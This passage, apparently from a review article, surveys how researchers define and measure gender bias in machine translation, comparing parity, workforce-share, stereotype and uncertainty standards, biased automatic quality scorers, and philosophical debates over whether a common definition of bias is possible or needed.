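GRAPE stands for "Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs". A score of 0 for the masculine means the system uses it exactly as often as the standard implies, and a score of 1 means twice as often.

The researchers wanted texts about all 436 occupations in an international classification, but they searched more than 250,000 real texts and found usable examples for only 43. So they had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 9,805 short English texts, including news reports and conversations, and had experts remove any that were not fluent or that revealed a person's gender. Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. The table gives the masculine GRAPE scores of three of the systems, with shares calculated from their parity scores.

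| System | Language | Masculine share | Score against parity | Score against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | French | 96% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Google Translate | Greek | 98.5% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 | French | 93.5% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 | Greek | 96% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| NLLB-1.3B | French | 83% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| NLLB-1.3B | Greek | 79% | 0.58 | 0.38 |

All three fail both tests. In French, the choice of standard makes almost no difference when judging totals, because the scores imply that men made up about 51% of the reference, which is close to half. The corresponding figure for Greek is about 57%.

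The workforce standard and parity give different results for some occupations. Women held more than 90% of specialised secretarial jobs in France in 2023, yet most of the systems used the masculine for these secretaries in over 80% of the French translations. That is a much greater fault by the workforce standard than by parity. On average, the systems gave the same gender every time to 293 of the 436 occupations, and only about 30 occupations were translated as masculine 30% to 70% of the time.

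Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues then used the psychologist Shinar's 1975 ratings to sort occupations by how masculine or feminine people consider them. In French, Google Translate used the masculine in about 98% of translations for stereotypically male occupations and about 97% for neutral ones, but only 55% for stereotypically female ones. This looks like a masculine default that stereotypes about women partly override. The outputs correlated slightly better with people's perceptions than with employment, much as Farkas and Németh had found with their Hungarian survey. But the ratings are about 50 years old, so they may understate how well the translations match what people think now.

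The formula leaves out neutral translations because employment statistics have no neutral category. Leaving them out made little difference to the results, since the systems kept the gender open in fewer than 15% of cases on average. But a developer whose system used neutral wording for every occupation would get no credit for it, even though that system would get a perfect score on Cho and colleagues' index.

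### A Basque version of an English test

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, applied the same formula to translation from Basque, using a Basque version of WinoMT. The original WinoMT tests whether systems follow the gender of "he" or "she", but Basque pronouns don't mark gender, so the Basque version tests how systems translate when gender is ambiguous. English sentences that differed only in the pronoun became identical in Basque, and removing the duplicates left 1,827 sentences. The researchers compared the Spanish and French translations with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service rather than with US figures.

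They first checked whether occupations with more women also had more feminine translations. For Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.44 for the translation system NLLB-200, 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 for the smallest Llama model. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these. All the systems still leaned towards the masculine, which even a high correlation does not rule out. If a system's share of feminine translations were exactly half of women's share in every occupation, the correlation would be 1, even though half of the expected feminine forms would be missing.

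GRAPE does register such a shortfall, but its scale can be misleading. In Spanish, housekeepers had the highest masculine score, 23.4, and tailors came second with 12.4. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers and 92.7% of tailors, so the masculine references are only 3.5% and 7.3%. These scores imply that the systems made about 85% of the housekeepers and about 98% of the tailors masculine. The housekeepers' score is nearly twice as high, even though fewer of them were made masculine, because the formula divides by the masculine reference, which is smaller for housekeepers. Farkas and Németh's bias score has the same property.

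Murillo and colleagues also tested translation in the opposite direction, into Basque. These translations seldom need to mark gender, so bias is unlikely to produce a wrong ending, but it could still make the translations worse. The researchers made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, had the systems translate them, and compared the quality. Most differences were small and not statistically significant, and the significant ones did not all favour the masculine.

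The same system can therefore default strongly to the masculine when translating from Basque and still translate men's and women's sentences into Basque about equally well. Murillo and colleagues warn that no score on their tests, high or low, is evidence about a system's bias in general.

### Sorting bias by where it might come from

*Gender bias in machine learning* (Menis-Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) uses employment figures, together with counts of gendered references in two large collections of text, to sort biased translations into three types, rather than to check whether a masculine translation matches the gender makeup of the workforce. Its team overlaps with that of *Assumed Identities*.

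| Type | In the texts | In the workforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-representational | One gender is rare | The same gender is rare | A masculine "plumber" (98% of UK plumbers were men in 2023) |
| Stereotypical | One gender is rare | The two are close to balanced | A masculine "professor" (56% of UK university teachers were men in 2023) |
| Algorithmic | No imbalance that would explain the choice | Not decisive | A masculine form for an occupation that the texts mostly present as female |

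The last example is hypothetical. A masculine "doctor" is stereotypical too, because women were 58.8% of doctors across 28 European countries in 2021. A feminine "nurse" is under-representational because, although most nurses are women, the translation leaves out the men.

Farkas and Németh's formula gives a bias score of zero for translating "plumber" and "professor" as masculine, since men are the majority in both jobs. Menis–Mastromichalakis and colleagues count both translations as bias because, in their view, a skewed workforce explains a translation but does not justify it. They want to tell policymakers which jobs need more women or men and which stereotypes persist although the jobs have changed, because these problems have different remedies.

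The scheme does not define when a translation is biased. Its examples are single phrases, but *Assumed Identities* argues that a single phrase can't be biased, so "the plumber" must represent a choice that a system makes repeatedly. The boundary between the first two types is also vague. A profession with 56% men counts as balanced and one with 98% does not, but many occupations fall in between.

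The names of the types also imply causes that the evidence cannot establish. The researchers counted genders in public collections of text, which may differ from the data used to train Google Translate or DeepL. Even if the systems were trained on those collections, a match between the genders in the texts and in the translations would not prove that the systems learned the association from the texts.

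### Should a system be uncertain when the source is?

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* that the probabilities a model assigns to possible wordings should reflect the information in the source. This standard needs neither a list of stereotypes nor a census. If an English sentence refers to a protester as "she", the model should give a high probability to the Spanish *la* and a low one to *el*. The researchers treat "they" as leaving the gender unknown, so if the sentence uses "they", the model should give the two words equal probability.

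Entropy is the usual measure of such uncertainty. With two options, one of which has probability *p*, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when the options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. At 90% to 10% it is 0.47.

In practice, Staliūnaitė and colleagues mostly use a broader version. They draw 128 translations of each sentence at random according to the model's probabilities and measure how much these differ in meaning. This picks up gender in verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. It also picks up differences unrelated to gender, so they compare each sentence with versions that differ only in the pronoun.

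They set three requirements for an unbiased model. When the source states a gender, the model should assign a higher probability to the correct translation than to the incorrect one. Cues such as stereotypes should not affect the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty should also be higher when the source leaves the gender open than when the source states it.

They tested two families of models, OPUS-MT and M2M100, on WinoMT sentences. The models that translated better did worse on the third requirement. In Spanish, M2M100 gave 71% of people the right gender when the source stated it, but its entropy was higher for those sentences (1.79) than for the ambiguous ones (1.45). In Russian, it was right only 48% of the time, but its entropy rose, as it should, from 1.83 to 2.29 when the gender was ambiguous.

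A model can be uncertain about gender when the source indicates it and certain when the source does not, which is the reverse of what it should do. Given the sentence "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", the Spanish OPUS-MT model made the mechanic feminine in 43 of 128 translations. When "they" replaced "she", so that the source no longer gave a gender, the model made the mechanic masculine in all 128.

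The researchers also tried to remove bias by making the model's internal representation of occupations more neutral. In Ukrainian, this raised the number of correctly feminine translations of "mechanic" with "she" from 72 to all 128. But it also made the mechanic feminine in every translation with "they". Both changes would look like progress if only feminine forms were counted, but the second is not an improvement by the uncertainty standard because it replaced one unfounded certainty about gender with another.

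It is less clear why the probabilities in an ambiguous case should be equal. If 90% of nurses are women, a defender of the workforce standard could reply that 90% is the right degree of belief. Staliūnaitė and colleagues treat associations between occupations and gender as cues that an ideal model disregards, which is a decision about what should count as evidence. Their third requirement is easier to accept than their ideal because it requires only more uncertainty in ambiguous cases, so a model that gave "she" a probability of 90% for nurses could meet it.

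Even a model with almost 1 bit of entropy would show every user "he" if "he" were slightly more probable and the model always output the more probable word. The uncertainty helps users only if the system acts on it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest offering several translations or asking for clarification.

### Three systems compared

To compare these definitions, suppose that 90% of nurses and 15% of engineers are women, and that three systems translate 100 Finnish sentences about nurses and 100 about engineers into English. None of the sentences indicates gender. System A always writes "he". System B writes "she" for every nurse and "he" for every engineer. System C picks "he" or "she" at random with equal probability for each sentence.

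| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" overall | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "She" for nurses / engineers | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Parity overall | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Parity within each occupation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Farkas and Németh's bias score, nurses / engineers | 8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2.3 |
| Stereotype rate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Masculine rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
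| Uncertainty about gender | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

System A scores 8 for nurses, which is (90 − 10)/10, because "he" is wrong for 90% of them and "she" would be wrong for 10%. System C's scores use its average error, which is 50% for both occupations. System A does as well as the coin on the stereotype rate.

System B always uses the pronoun of the majority, so it passes the version of the workforce standard that Farkas and Németh designed for systems with one fixed answer. But it misses the actual shares by 10 percentage points for nurses and 15 for engineers. It also breaks Prates and colleagues' rule that a system should not use "he" more often than the share of men in an occupation, because it always uses "he" for engineers and only 85% of them are men. Its stereotype rate is the highest possible.

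Unlike a coin toss or a fixed answer, a fourth system could match the workforce exactly by writing "she" for 90% of the nurses and 15% of the engineers, chosen at random. Its masculine shares would be 10% and 85%, so its stereotype rate under GEST's formula would be 0.85 − 0.10, or 0.75, which is highly stereotypical. In general, matching the workforce gives a stereotype rate of zero only if the two groups of occupations have the same average share of women.

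Matching the workforce also conflicts with parity. Let *s* be the share of women in an occupation and *d* the share of its translations that use "she". Parity within the occupation requires *d* = ½, and an exact match with the workforce requires *d* = *s*. A system can therefore meet both standards only if women make up exactly half of the occupation. A system that always gives the same answer for an occupation can never meet parity within it, because *d* is then either 0 or 1.

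Totals can hide this conflict. Across both occupations, the workforce standard calls for (90 + 15)/2, or 52.5%, of the pronouns to be "she", and parity calls for 50%. System B's total is exactly 50%, so it meets parity and comes close to the workforce standard, even though it gives all nurses the same pronoun and all engineers the same pronoun.

If each system uses its own policy only when the source gives no gender, all three could still translate gender correctly whenever the source states it. All three would then get perfect scores on WinoMT. A measure of prior leaning would distinguish System A from the other two, but if it combined the results for both occupations, it could not distinguish System B from System C, because each uses masculine forms half the time.

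The verdicts change again if the sentences describe real people. A representative group of 100 nurses and 100 engineers would include 105 women and 95 men.

| System | Wrong about women | Wrong about men | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 of 105 | 0 of 95 | 105 of 200 |
| B | 15 of 105 | 10 of 95 | 25 of 200 |
| C (on average) | 52.5 of 105 | 47.5 of 95 | 100 of 200 |

System B makes by far the fewest mistakes, and its error rates for women (14%) and men (11%) are similar. But it is wrong about every female engineer and every male nurse. Someone who objects to stereotypes will probably think these errors matter more than the average error rate, though someone who mainly wants to avoid making corrections might still choose System B.

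### Automatic scorers that favour one gender

Many developers judge their systems by quality estimation, and few do so by counting pronouns. In quality estimation, a program rates a translation by comparing it with the source, without needing a human translation for reference. Developers use the ratings to discard poor training examples and to choose the best of several candidate translations, so a program that favours one gender can change which translations users see.

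*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) defines a biased translation scorer in two parts. When the source gives no gender, the scorer systematically rates one gender's version higher. When the source does give a gender, the scorer more often fails to give the correct version the higher score for one gender than for the other. The definition covers both kinds of case, which researchers usually test separately in translation systems.

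This definition is also easier to apply than those for translation systems. A system that returns one English sentence has to choose between "he" and "she", but a scorer can give both versions the same rating. Researchers therefore don't need census figures or a coin toss to define an unbiased scorer. They can see a preference in a single pair of sentences, but need many pairs to show that it is systematic.

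Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 scorers on translations from English into eight languages. Most rated masculine versions higher than feminine ones when the source gave no gender, and most rated neutral versions lower than gendered ones. Zaranis and colleagues argue that a neutral version should ideally score higher, because it is inclusive and keeps the meaning.

When the sentence itself made the gender clear, most scorers chose the wrong version more often for women than for men. When the clue was in the preceding sentence, one scorer, CometKiwi 22, chose wrongly in 28% of cases if the researchers supplied that sentence only in English, and in 19% if they also supplied its translation. But with the translation, errors about women went from 0.84 to 6.7 times as frequent as errors about men, a change that the overall error rate does not show.

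*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 language pairs, with English, Turkish and Finnish as sources. It gave ten scorers masculine and feminine versions of the same texts about occupations. All ten rated the two versions differently, often in line with stereotypes. The scorers favoured the masculine for plumbers and ships' engineers, and the feminine for midwives and child care workers. They also leaned towards the masculine overall. The strongest average preference for the masculine was 18% of a scorer's observed range, against 7% for the feminine.

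The differences can look negligible. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, report that CometKiwi 22 rated feminine Spanish translations 98.3% as highly as masculine ones. Their method generates versions in other genders and relies more on a language model's judgement when the ratings vary a lot across genders. It raised the figure to 99.5%. With this correction, neutral translations still scored slightly below gendered ones in all three languages tested.

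A small difference in ratings can determine what users see when a developer uses the ratings to select translations. Suppose System C produces both a "he" version and a "she" version of every sentence, and the developer adds a scorer to pick the better one. If the scorer always rates "he" slightly higher, users will see "he" every time, and the output will be the same as System A's. Zaranis and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in real systems, where choosing among candidate translations by their ratings improved the measured quality and increased the gender bias. Feminine translations also fell below the cut-off for training data more often than equally good masculine ones, which would leave later systems with fewer feminine forms to learn from.

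## Why no common definition has emerged, and whether one is needed (2021 to 2026)

Researchers can settle on a definition of bias only if they say which one they are using. Several reviews have checked how often papers state their definition.

### How often researchers say what they mean

For their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive for computational linguistics, on 11 December 2024 for titles and abstracts that combined terms like "translation" with "gender" or "bias". They found 308 papers and kept the 133 that were mainly about automatic translation and the gender of people. Two of the reviewers each read half of these and recorded their features under 11 headings, including whether the paper engaged with bias as a social matter.

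Of the 133 papers, 108 are explicitly about gender bias. The other 25 deal with gender without calling anything biased, for instance by treating it as a feature to control, like formality. Fifty-eight of the 108 discuss how bias might harm already disadvantaged groups. The remaining 50 treat bias purely as a technical problem of data or differences between languages.

These figures do not measure how many papers use each definition. A paper can define bias precisely, as a gap between two accuracy scores, and still be among the 50 because it never mentions harm. In their discussion, the reviewers state that there is no consensus on an unbiased system, which is a judgement rather than the result of a count. But the early pronoun studies support it. Prates and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Farkas and Németh all translated short sentences about occupations into English, but each group had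 a different idea of a perfect result.

Ghosh and Wilson studied how bias is defined in AI research as a whole. They collected 189 papers on social bias, 151 of which dealt with gender, from four leading publication venues over ten years. They report that 155 of the 189 gave no working definition of bias.

| What the paper offers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A definition in words | 34 | 18% |
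| Only a metric or mathematical definition | 94 | 50% |
| Only examples of biased behaviour | 61 | 32% |

The figure of 155 depends on not counting formulas as definitions. If formulas counted, 128 of the 189 papers (68%) would have defined bias. One of the papers, about image search, defines gender bias as the normalised difference between the numbers of images of each gender. This is a definition with parity as its standard, but it doesn't include a reason for choosing parity.

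It is unclear whether papers have become more likely to define bias since Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers in 2020 to explain what they mean by it. Ghosh and Wilson write in their abstract that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition appeared in the past five years, but in their introduction they write "74 of these 136". One of these must be a mistake, and 94 is also the number of papers that offered only a metric. Ghosh and Wilson found only three later papers that defined bias with explicit reference to the 2020 recommendation.

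Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, found a much higher figure for research on bias between cultures. Of 20 papers from 2025, 15 defined bias concretely, but only 9 gave clear moral reasons for calling it a problem, and 12 described the people directly affected only vaguely or not at all. Bhandari selected and coded the papers alone, so these figures are rough. Bhandari also writes in the introduction that the literature "fails to accurately define bias", which is harsher than the finding that three-quarters of the papers defined it concretely.

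The difference between 18% and 75% seems to come mostly from what each review counted as a definition. Bhandari describes several papers as defining bias by a gap in performance, such as worse results on images from outside the West. Ghosh and Wilson would probably have put some of these papers in their "metric" row. In both reviews, researchers seem to state what they are measuring much more often than they explain why it is wrong.

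Gautam (2025), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, suggests more charitably that researchers leave words like "bias" undefined because each subfield already has a shared understanding of them, which guides the datasets and metrics they build. Gautam makes this remark in describing a university seminar and did not test it. It is partly true in MT. Almost everyone in the field would recognise "He is a doctor. She is a nurse" as an example of the problem, but definitions differ on what the system should have written instead.

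### Languages, data and benchmarks

Definitions vary partly because gender errors differ between languages. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues translated an Italian sentence in which a man recalls wanting since boyhood to be *un ballerino sexy* ("a sexy dancer"). DeepL and Google Translate made the dancer a woman in German (*eine sexy Tänzerin*), while ChatGPT and Gemini kept him male. Italian and German both mark gender here, so the translation required no guessing. The error counts as bias if bias means getting a stated gender wrong or following a stereotype, but not if it means defaulting to the masculine.

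Savoldi and colleagues also translated "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. The girl's partner was always translated as a man, which could reflect either a masculine default or an assumption that couples are heterosexual. The boy's sentence helps distinguish the two explanations, because a masculine default would give him a male partner, while an assumption of heterosexuality would give him a female one. His partner was usually translated as a man too, and they suggest that the default may have overridden the assumption. Someone who tested only the girl's sentence could have reported the same output as either gender bias or bias about sexual orientation. Only five of the 133 papers looked at how gender interacts with another characteristic.

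Most researchers see few of these differences, because they work on the same languages. English and German appear together in 58 of the studies, English and French in 47, and English and Spanish in 46. Outside the 25 most studied pairs, no pair appears in more than two studies.

The available data also influence what researchers count as bias. In Ghosh and Wilson's review, researchers often explained that they studied gender because large datasets with gender labels exist. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation, often attributing it to the datasets. Researchers studying translation can use employment statistics to find the percentage of women in hundreds of occupations, but they have no such figures for neighbours or passengers.

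Choosing a benchmark can commit researchers to a definition of bias that they never state. Of the 11 popular MT benchmarks that Savoldi and colleagues list, six are meant to contain only sentences that make the person's gender clear, three contain only ambiguous ones, and two contain both. Four of the 11 score only the words for occupations. A team that reports a result from one of the first six has adopted a definition of bias as mishandling a gender that the sentence makes clear.

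Benchmarks influence which source texts count as ambiguous. In 118 of the 133 papers, researchers worked with single sentences. This suited older systems, some of which could take in about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Savoldi and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from 2024, could take in two million. In a single-sentence test, a person's gender can therefore count as unknown even when such a system could find it elsewhere in the text.

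Better data and broader tests would remove only some of the disagreement. Prates and colleagues and Farkas and Németh both translated Hungarian sentences into English with Google Translate and compared the pronouns with employment figures. But Prates and colleagues treated men's share of the workforce as a limit on how often the system should use male pronouns, while Farkas and Németh treated it as the share the system should match. They therefore disagreed about a system that writes "she" for an engineer. More statistics about engineers could not settle this, because the dispute is over whether a translation should mirror the labour market.

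### An experiment with definitions

Researchers who study bias in the news have a similar problem. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of 115 datasets, which found that most relied on varying and often unstated definitions. The paper reports an experiment that tested whether the definition used affects the labels.

In one study, 354 people in the United States each read six news articles from a set of 300 and rated every article for four kinds of bias, including gender bias. For each kind, participants received one of three definitions at random, in either a short or a long version. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the article was biased, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

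| Definition of gender bias | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People of one gender are more visible, for instance as experts | 2.33 |
| The article relies on gender stereotypes | 2.02 |
| The article dwells on looks or family life when these are irrelevant | 2.03 |

People given the first definition found more gender bias in the same set of articles. The definition made a larger difference for "linguistic bias", which had an average rating of 3.77 when defined as loaded words and 2.97 when defined as demeaning labels. A longer explanation with more examples affected only the linguistic bias ratings, and by less than the choice of definition did.

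This is good evidence that two datasets labelled "gender bias" may not measure the same thing. However, the effect was small for gender, where the choice of definition accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings.

A shared definition did not make people agree, either. Wessel and colleagues measured agreement among participants who rated the same article under the same definition, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.11 for gender bias, with a margin of error that included zero, and 0.56 for political bias, where the choice of definition also mattered least. Wessel and colleagues think people share a relatively stable idea of political bias. If so, a shared understanding can sometimes produce agreement that a written definition cannot, which is close to Gautam's point.

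Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o followed the definitions more closely than people did. The largest gap between the average ratings for two gender definitions was about 0.3 points for people, 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and almost 1 for GPT-4o. A small Llama model hardly changed its ratings, because it gave nearly every article the lowest score for gender bias. MT researchers increasingly use language models to judge translations, so the wording of the instructions could affect results more than it would with human judges.

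The experiment is more relevant to disputes over stereotypes, where judges have to interpret a text, than to tests of stated gender. Whether *panadero* is masculine is a much narrower question than whether an article is biased, and native speakers who checked translations for WinoMT agreed 90% of the time.

### A definition with a blank in it

One remedy is a definition general enough to cover all the others. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that public discussions used "algorithmic bias" for so many different problems that the term had little coherent content. They proposed defining bias neutrally, as any deviation from a standard, which is the definition that Edenberg and Wood criticise.

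Under this definition, the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London cite US figures in which women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the population, which is about half women. Whether either is morally biased depends on what its share of women ought to be and why the actual share differs. Danks and London add that a low share of women may be stronger evidence of unfairness than a low share of men, because women have historically faced discrimination at work.

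Developers may have to accept one bias to avoid another. Danks and London imagine a program that allocates healthcare and so affects the population's future health. Its developers might train it on data that show the distribution they want rather than the one that exists. This would make the program statistically biased in order to avoid moral bias. The same reasoning would justify training a translation system on text in which half of the engineers are women, even though that does not match employment figures.

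They also give the example of a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. Its behaviour might match traffic in that city perfectly and still be biased for driving across the United States. The right comparison depends on where people will use the car. A translation system's pronouns may likewise match the gender balance of the American workforce but not that of the Hungarian one.

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues for a stricter theory, in which objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. For example, a referee who tends to favour one team departs from the norm of impartiality. Kelly also allows a sense of the word that implies no criticism, as when a coin is called biased because it does not land heads half the time.

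The two theories differ on bad standards. Suppose someone insisted that every job title should be masculine. On Danks and London's definition, a system that correctly wrote *la panadera* for a female baker would be biased relative to that standard, because it deviates from it. On Kelly's, the system would not be objectionably biased, because the rule is not a genuine norm. Calling a system biased is a more serious accusation on Kelly's definition, but using that definition requires people to agree on which norms are genuine.

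Kelly also observes that people's judgments about who is biased depend on their views about the subject. Someone who thinks translations should mirror employment will regard a system that writes "she" for half of all engineers as slanted towards women, while someone who favours parity will think a system that matches the workforce is slanted towards men. Both may be applying Kelly's definition correctly, but with different norms.

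If researchers all defined bias as "a systematic departure from a standard", they would share a partial definition even if they chose different standards. Random errors would not count as bias in this sense, and neither would Mitchell's inductive bias, which involves no standard. Researchers could also stop arguing about some results. Physicists don't argue about whether a seated passenger on a train is moving, because the passenger is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the ground. Researchers could likewise agree that the same pronouns match an equal split between genders but depart from the gender proportions of the workforce.

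The comparison with physics fails when someone has to build a system. Physicists can describe the passenger either way without deciding which is right, but a developer has to choose how the system will translate "engineer". The shared definition doesn't help with that choice. Researchers who accepted it would agree about what a claim of bias means but would still disagree about which systems are biased.

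### Concepts that people keep arguing about

Some concepts may be especially likely to cause lasting disagreement. In a 1956 essay, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called them "essentially contested", with examples including art, democracy and social justice. People use these words to praise things that have several parts, but they disagree about which parts matter most, and what the words mean can change with circumstances. Disputes can therefore continue even when everyone understands the word and argues reasonably.

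In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) treat fairness in computer systems as a construct, meaning an abstract quality that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can measure. Two researchers who use different measures may disagree about how to measure the same quality, or they may have different qualities in mind.

Experiments can help resolve some disagreements about gender bias in MT, but not others. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues found that BLEU scores hardly predict how much extra work feminine translations take, which gives anyone using the scores to estimate that work a reason to stop. But someone who chooses parity over the workforce standard has a different idea of what a fair set of translations looks like, and an experiment of this kind would not change that idea.

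Fair translation seems to fit most of Gallie's description. It can include keeping the meaning, treating women and men alike, not making assumptions about strangers, and using the words people choose for themselves. Some Italian women want a feminine job title because it makes women visible, while the conductor Beatrice Venezi asked for the masculine *direttore*, and neither side has misunderstood the word "fair".

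The match is not perfect, because Gallie thought that people who dispute such a concept also look back to a shared example of it, whose value they all accept. MT researchers mostly share an example of failure, the Finnish doctor and nurse. This may help explain why they can agree that a translation is bad without agreeing on what a good one would be.

Not every part of the subject is contested. No definition considered here makes the masculine *el panadero* right for a baker whom the source calls "she". Calling gender bias an essentially contested concept without adding this would make a plain error look like a matter of opinion. Where people do disagree, researchers have more reason to say what they mean by gender bias, because readers cannot assume it.

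### Separating bias from harm

Ghosh and Wilson want researchers to stop using "bias" and "harm" interchangeably. In their view, a bias is only a slant, like an opinion, and nobody can remove every slant from a system. Harm is a bad effect on someone and has to be shown separately. They imagine a program that offers flu vaccines first to older adults and young children. It treats age groups unequally, but for a good reason, because those two groups are more likely to become seriously ill. They advise researchers to identify harm by consulting the people who encounter a system's output.

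This division would suit translation. A researcher could first report that a system uses masculine forms for 86% of people whose gender is ambiguous, which readers could accept whatever their politics. The researcher could then ask whether this harms anyone, using separate evidence such as the finding that editors took about twice as long to produce feminine versions as masculine ones.

Ghosh and Wilson's proposal to separate bias from harm does not fit well with their own count. If a bias is merely a slant, a formula for the size of the slant is a reasonable definition of it. The 94 papers that offered only a metric would then be closer to the recommended usage than the review suggests, and their fault would be failing to investigate harm. Measuring a slant also requires a baseline, so researchers would still have to choose between parity and the gender makeup of the workforce.

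Another risk is that researchers would do only the first part. Fifty of the 108 MT papers on gender bias already do not discuss its social effects, and a neutral definition would give researchers no reason to start.

The proposal also requires "bias" to have a neutral sense, and philosophers dispute whether it does. Kelly claims that it does. Berker argues against this claim in *Comments on Kelly* (2025), and Kelly answers Berker and two other critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). Ghosh and Wilson accept that the public will continue to hear the word as a criticism. A researcher who wants only to report the 86% could avoid the problem by calling it a "masculine skew".

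### Replacing the word

Murray-Rust and colleagues go further and propose replacing "bias" with "positionality" for the general use of language models. The term comes from feminist theories of knowledge and refers to the position from which someone speaks, which they can describe, take responsibility for and defend against challenges. Murray-Rust and colleagues object that "bias" suggests an unbiased system is possible. When someone asks a language model for a story, there is no law or correct answer to deviate from, but the story still reflects a point of view.

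They describe a model's position as built up in layers: the texts it learns from, its further training, the instructions a company gives it, the application around it and the conversation itself. At each layer, they distinguish the position of the people involved, the behaviour those people intend and the behaviour that results. For a translation, this would mean asking who wrote the texts in which doctors are men, who rated the model's answers during training, and whether the company had told the model what to do when a person's gender is unknown.

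This approach can raise questions that a bias score leaves out. Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss rules that require people to use their real names online, an example from Miceli and colleagues. Asking whether such a rule is biased can distract from asking what a real name is and whether the rule is necessary. Similarly, debating the right share of "she" for doctors can distract from asking why the system has to give the doctor a gender.

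Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that the word "bias" works when there is a standard outside the system to compare against. They list round-trip translation (translating a text into another language and back) among the limited situations in which researchers can measure bias. The word suits translation in general better than storytelling, because a translation can misrepresent its source.

But the boundary is becoming less clear. Savoldi and colleagues point out that someone may ask a language model to translate a text, shorten it and change its tone in one request. A summary can leave out a person's gender without being wrong, so a missing "she" is no longer necessarily an error. The source text becomes less useful as a standard for judging the output as requests give the model more freedom.

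Murray-Rust and colleagues raise two objections to their own use of positionality. It applies a concept developed by and for people whose knowledge others had dismissed to corporate products. It also describes a model as if it were a speaker, although a model has no life experience and nobody can hold it to account. They reply that they are using positionality to criticise the excessive trust people place in these systems, and that this does not commit them to the view that models are speakers.

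A more practical difficulty is that describing a system's position does not show whether that position is acceptable. A company could openly say that its system uses masculine forms for everyone and keep using them. When a woman's "I am happy" is translated as the masculine *je suis heureux*, "the system has a position" is also a weaker complaint than "the translation is wrong". The idea seems most useful as a demand for disclosure. If companies published what their systems do when the gender is unknown, users could choose between systems or object.

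### Several norms, but not any norm

Even if reasonable people use different norms, some norms are worse than others because they contradict the source text. A norm that makes mechanics masculine even when the source uses "she" fails as a norm for translation, however closely it matches the gender makeup of the workforce.

Facts can rule out other targets. Someone who defends a target because it reflects employment has to use figures for the right country and period, just as the developers of the self-driving car have to consider where people will use it. A researcher who objects to "he" for nurses but not to "she" for engineers also needs a reason for treating the cases differently. Danks and London's point about past discrimination could provide one, but it does not imply any particular percentage.

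The wishes of the people in a text also matter. When a woman writes about herself, her own gender is the right standard for the translation, regardless of census figures. Those figures are a more plausible standard for an invented engineer, because no real person's wishes could override them.

Several norms pass these tests, and some of them are compatible. A system can follow the pronoun when there is one and use neutral wording otherwise, and GeNTE tests for both. Parity and the workforce standard conflict for most occupations, but the choice between them can depend on the purpose of the translation. A historian reading old job advertisements may want to know which gender the employer probably had in mind. An employer translating a new advertisement, however, should not want the system to guess that the successful applicant will be a man.

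### What a common definition would be for

Researchers can compare two systems without a common definition of bias if they use the same test. People who disagree about what bias means can still agree that one system got more of the WinoMT sentences right. To combine results from different studies, researchers need to know which standard each study used, and preferably to have the raw counts.

A government or company that requires "unbiased" translations has to choose a definition, because otherwise the seller can pick whichever standard its system meets. For example, a system that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man can pass a test of overall parity. But the buyer can write a definition into the contract without waiting for the field to adopt it.

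The most modest proposal is for authors to state their definition in each paper, as Blodgett and colleagues urged. Bhandari suggests that authors also state whom a system affects, how, and whether the effect is good or bad. Wessel and colleagues recommend publishing the exact wording of the definition given to the people who label the data. They also advise researchers who use language models for labelling to use at least two conceptually different definitions and report how much the results vary.

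That last recommendation would be just as useful for scoring translations. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues did something similar when they compared the same French and Greek translations with both parity and employment figures. Google Translate's overall preference for masculine forms was far from both standards, so it was a problem by either one, but the result for secretaries in France depended heavily on which standard was used. Reporting both scores shows readers where the choice of standard matters, which they could not see from a single agreed score.

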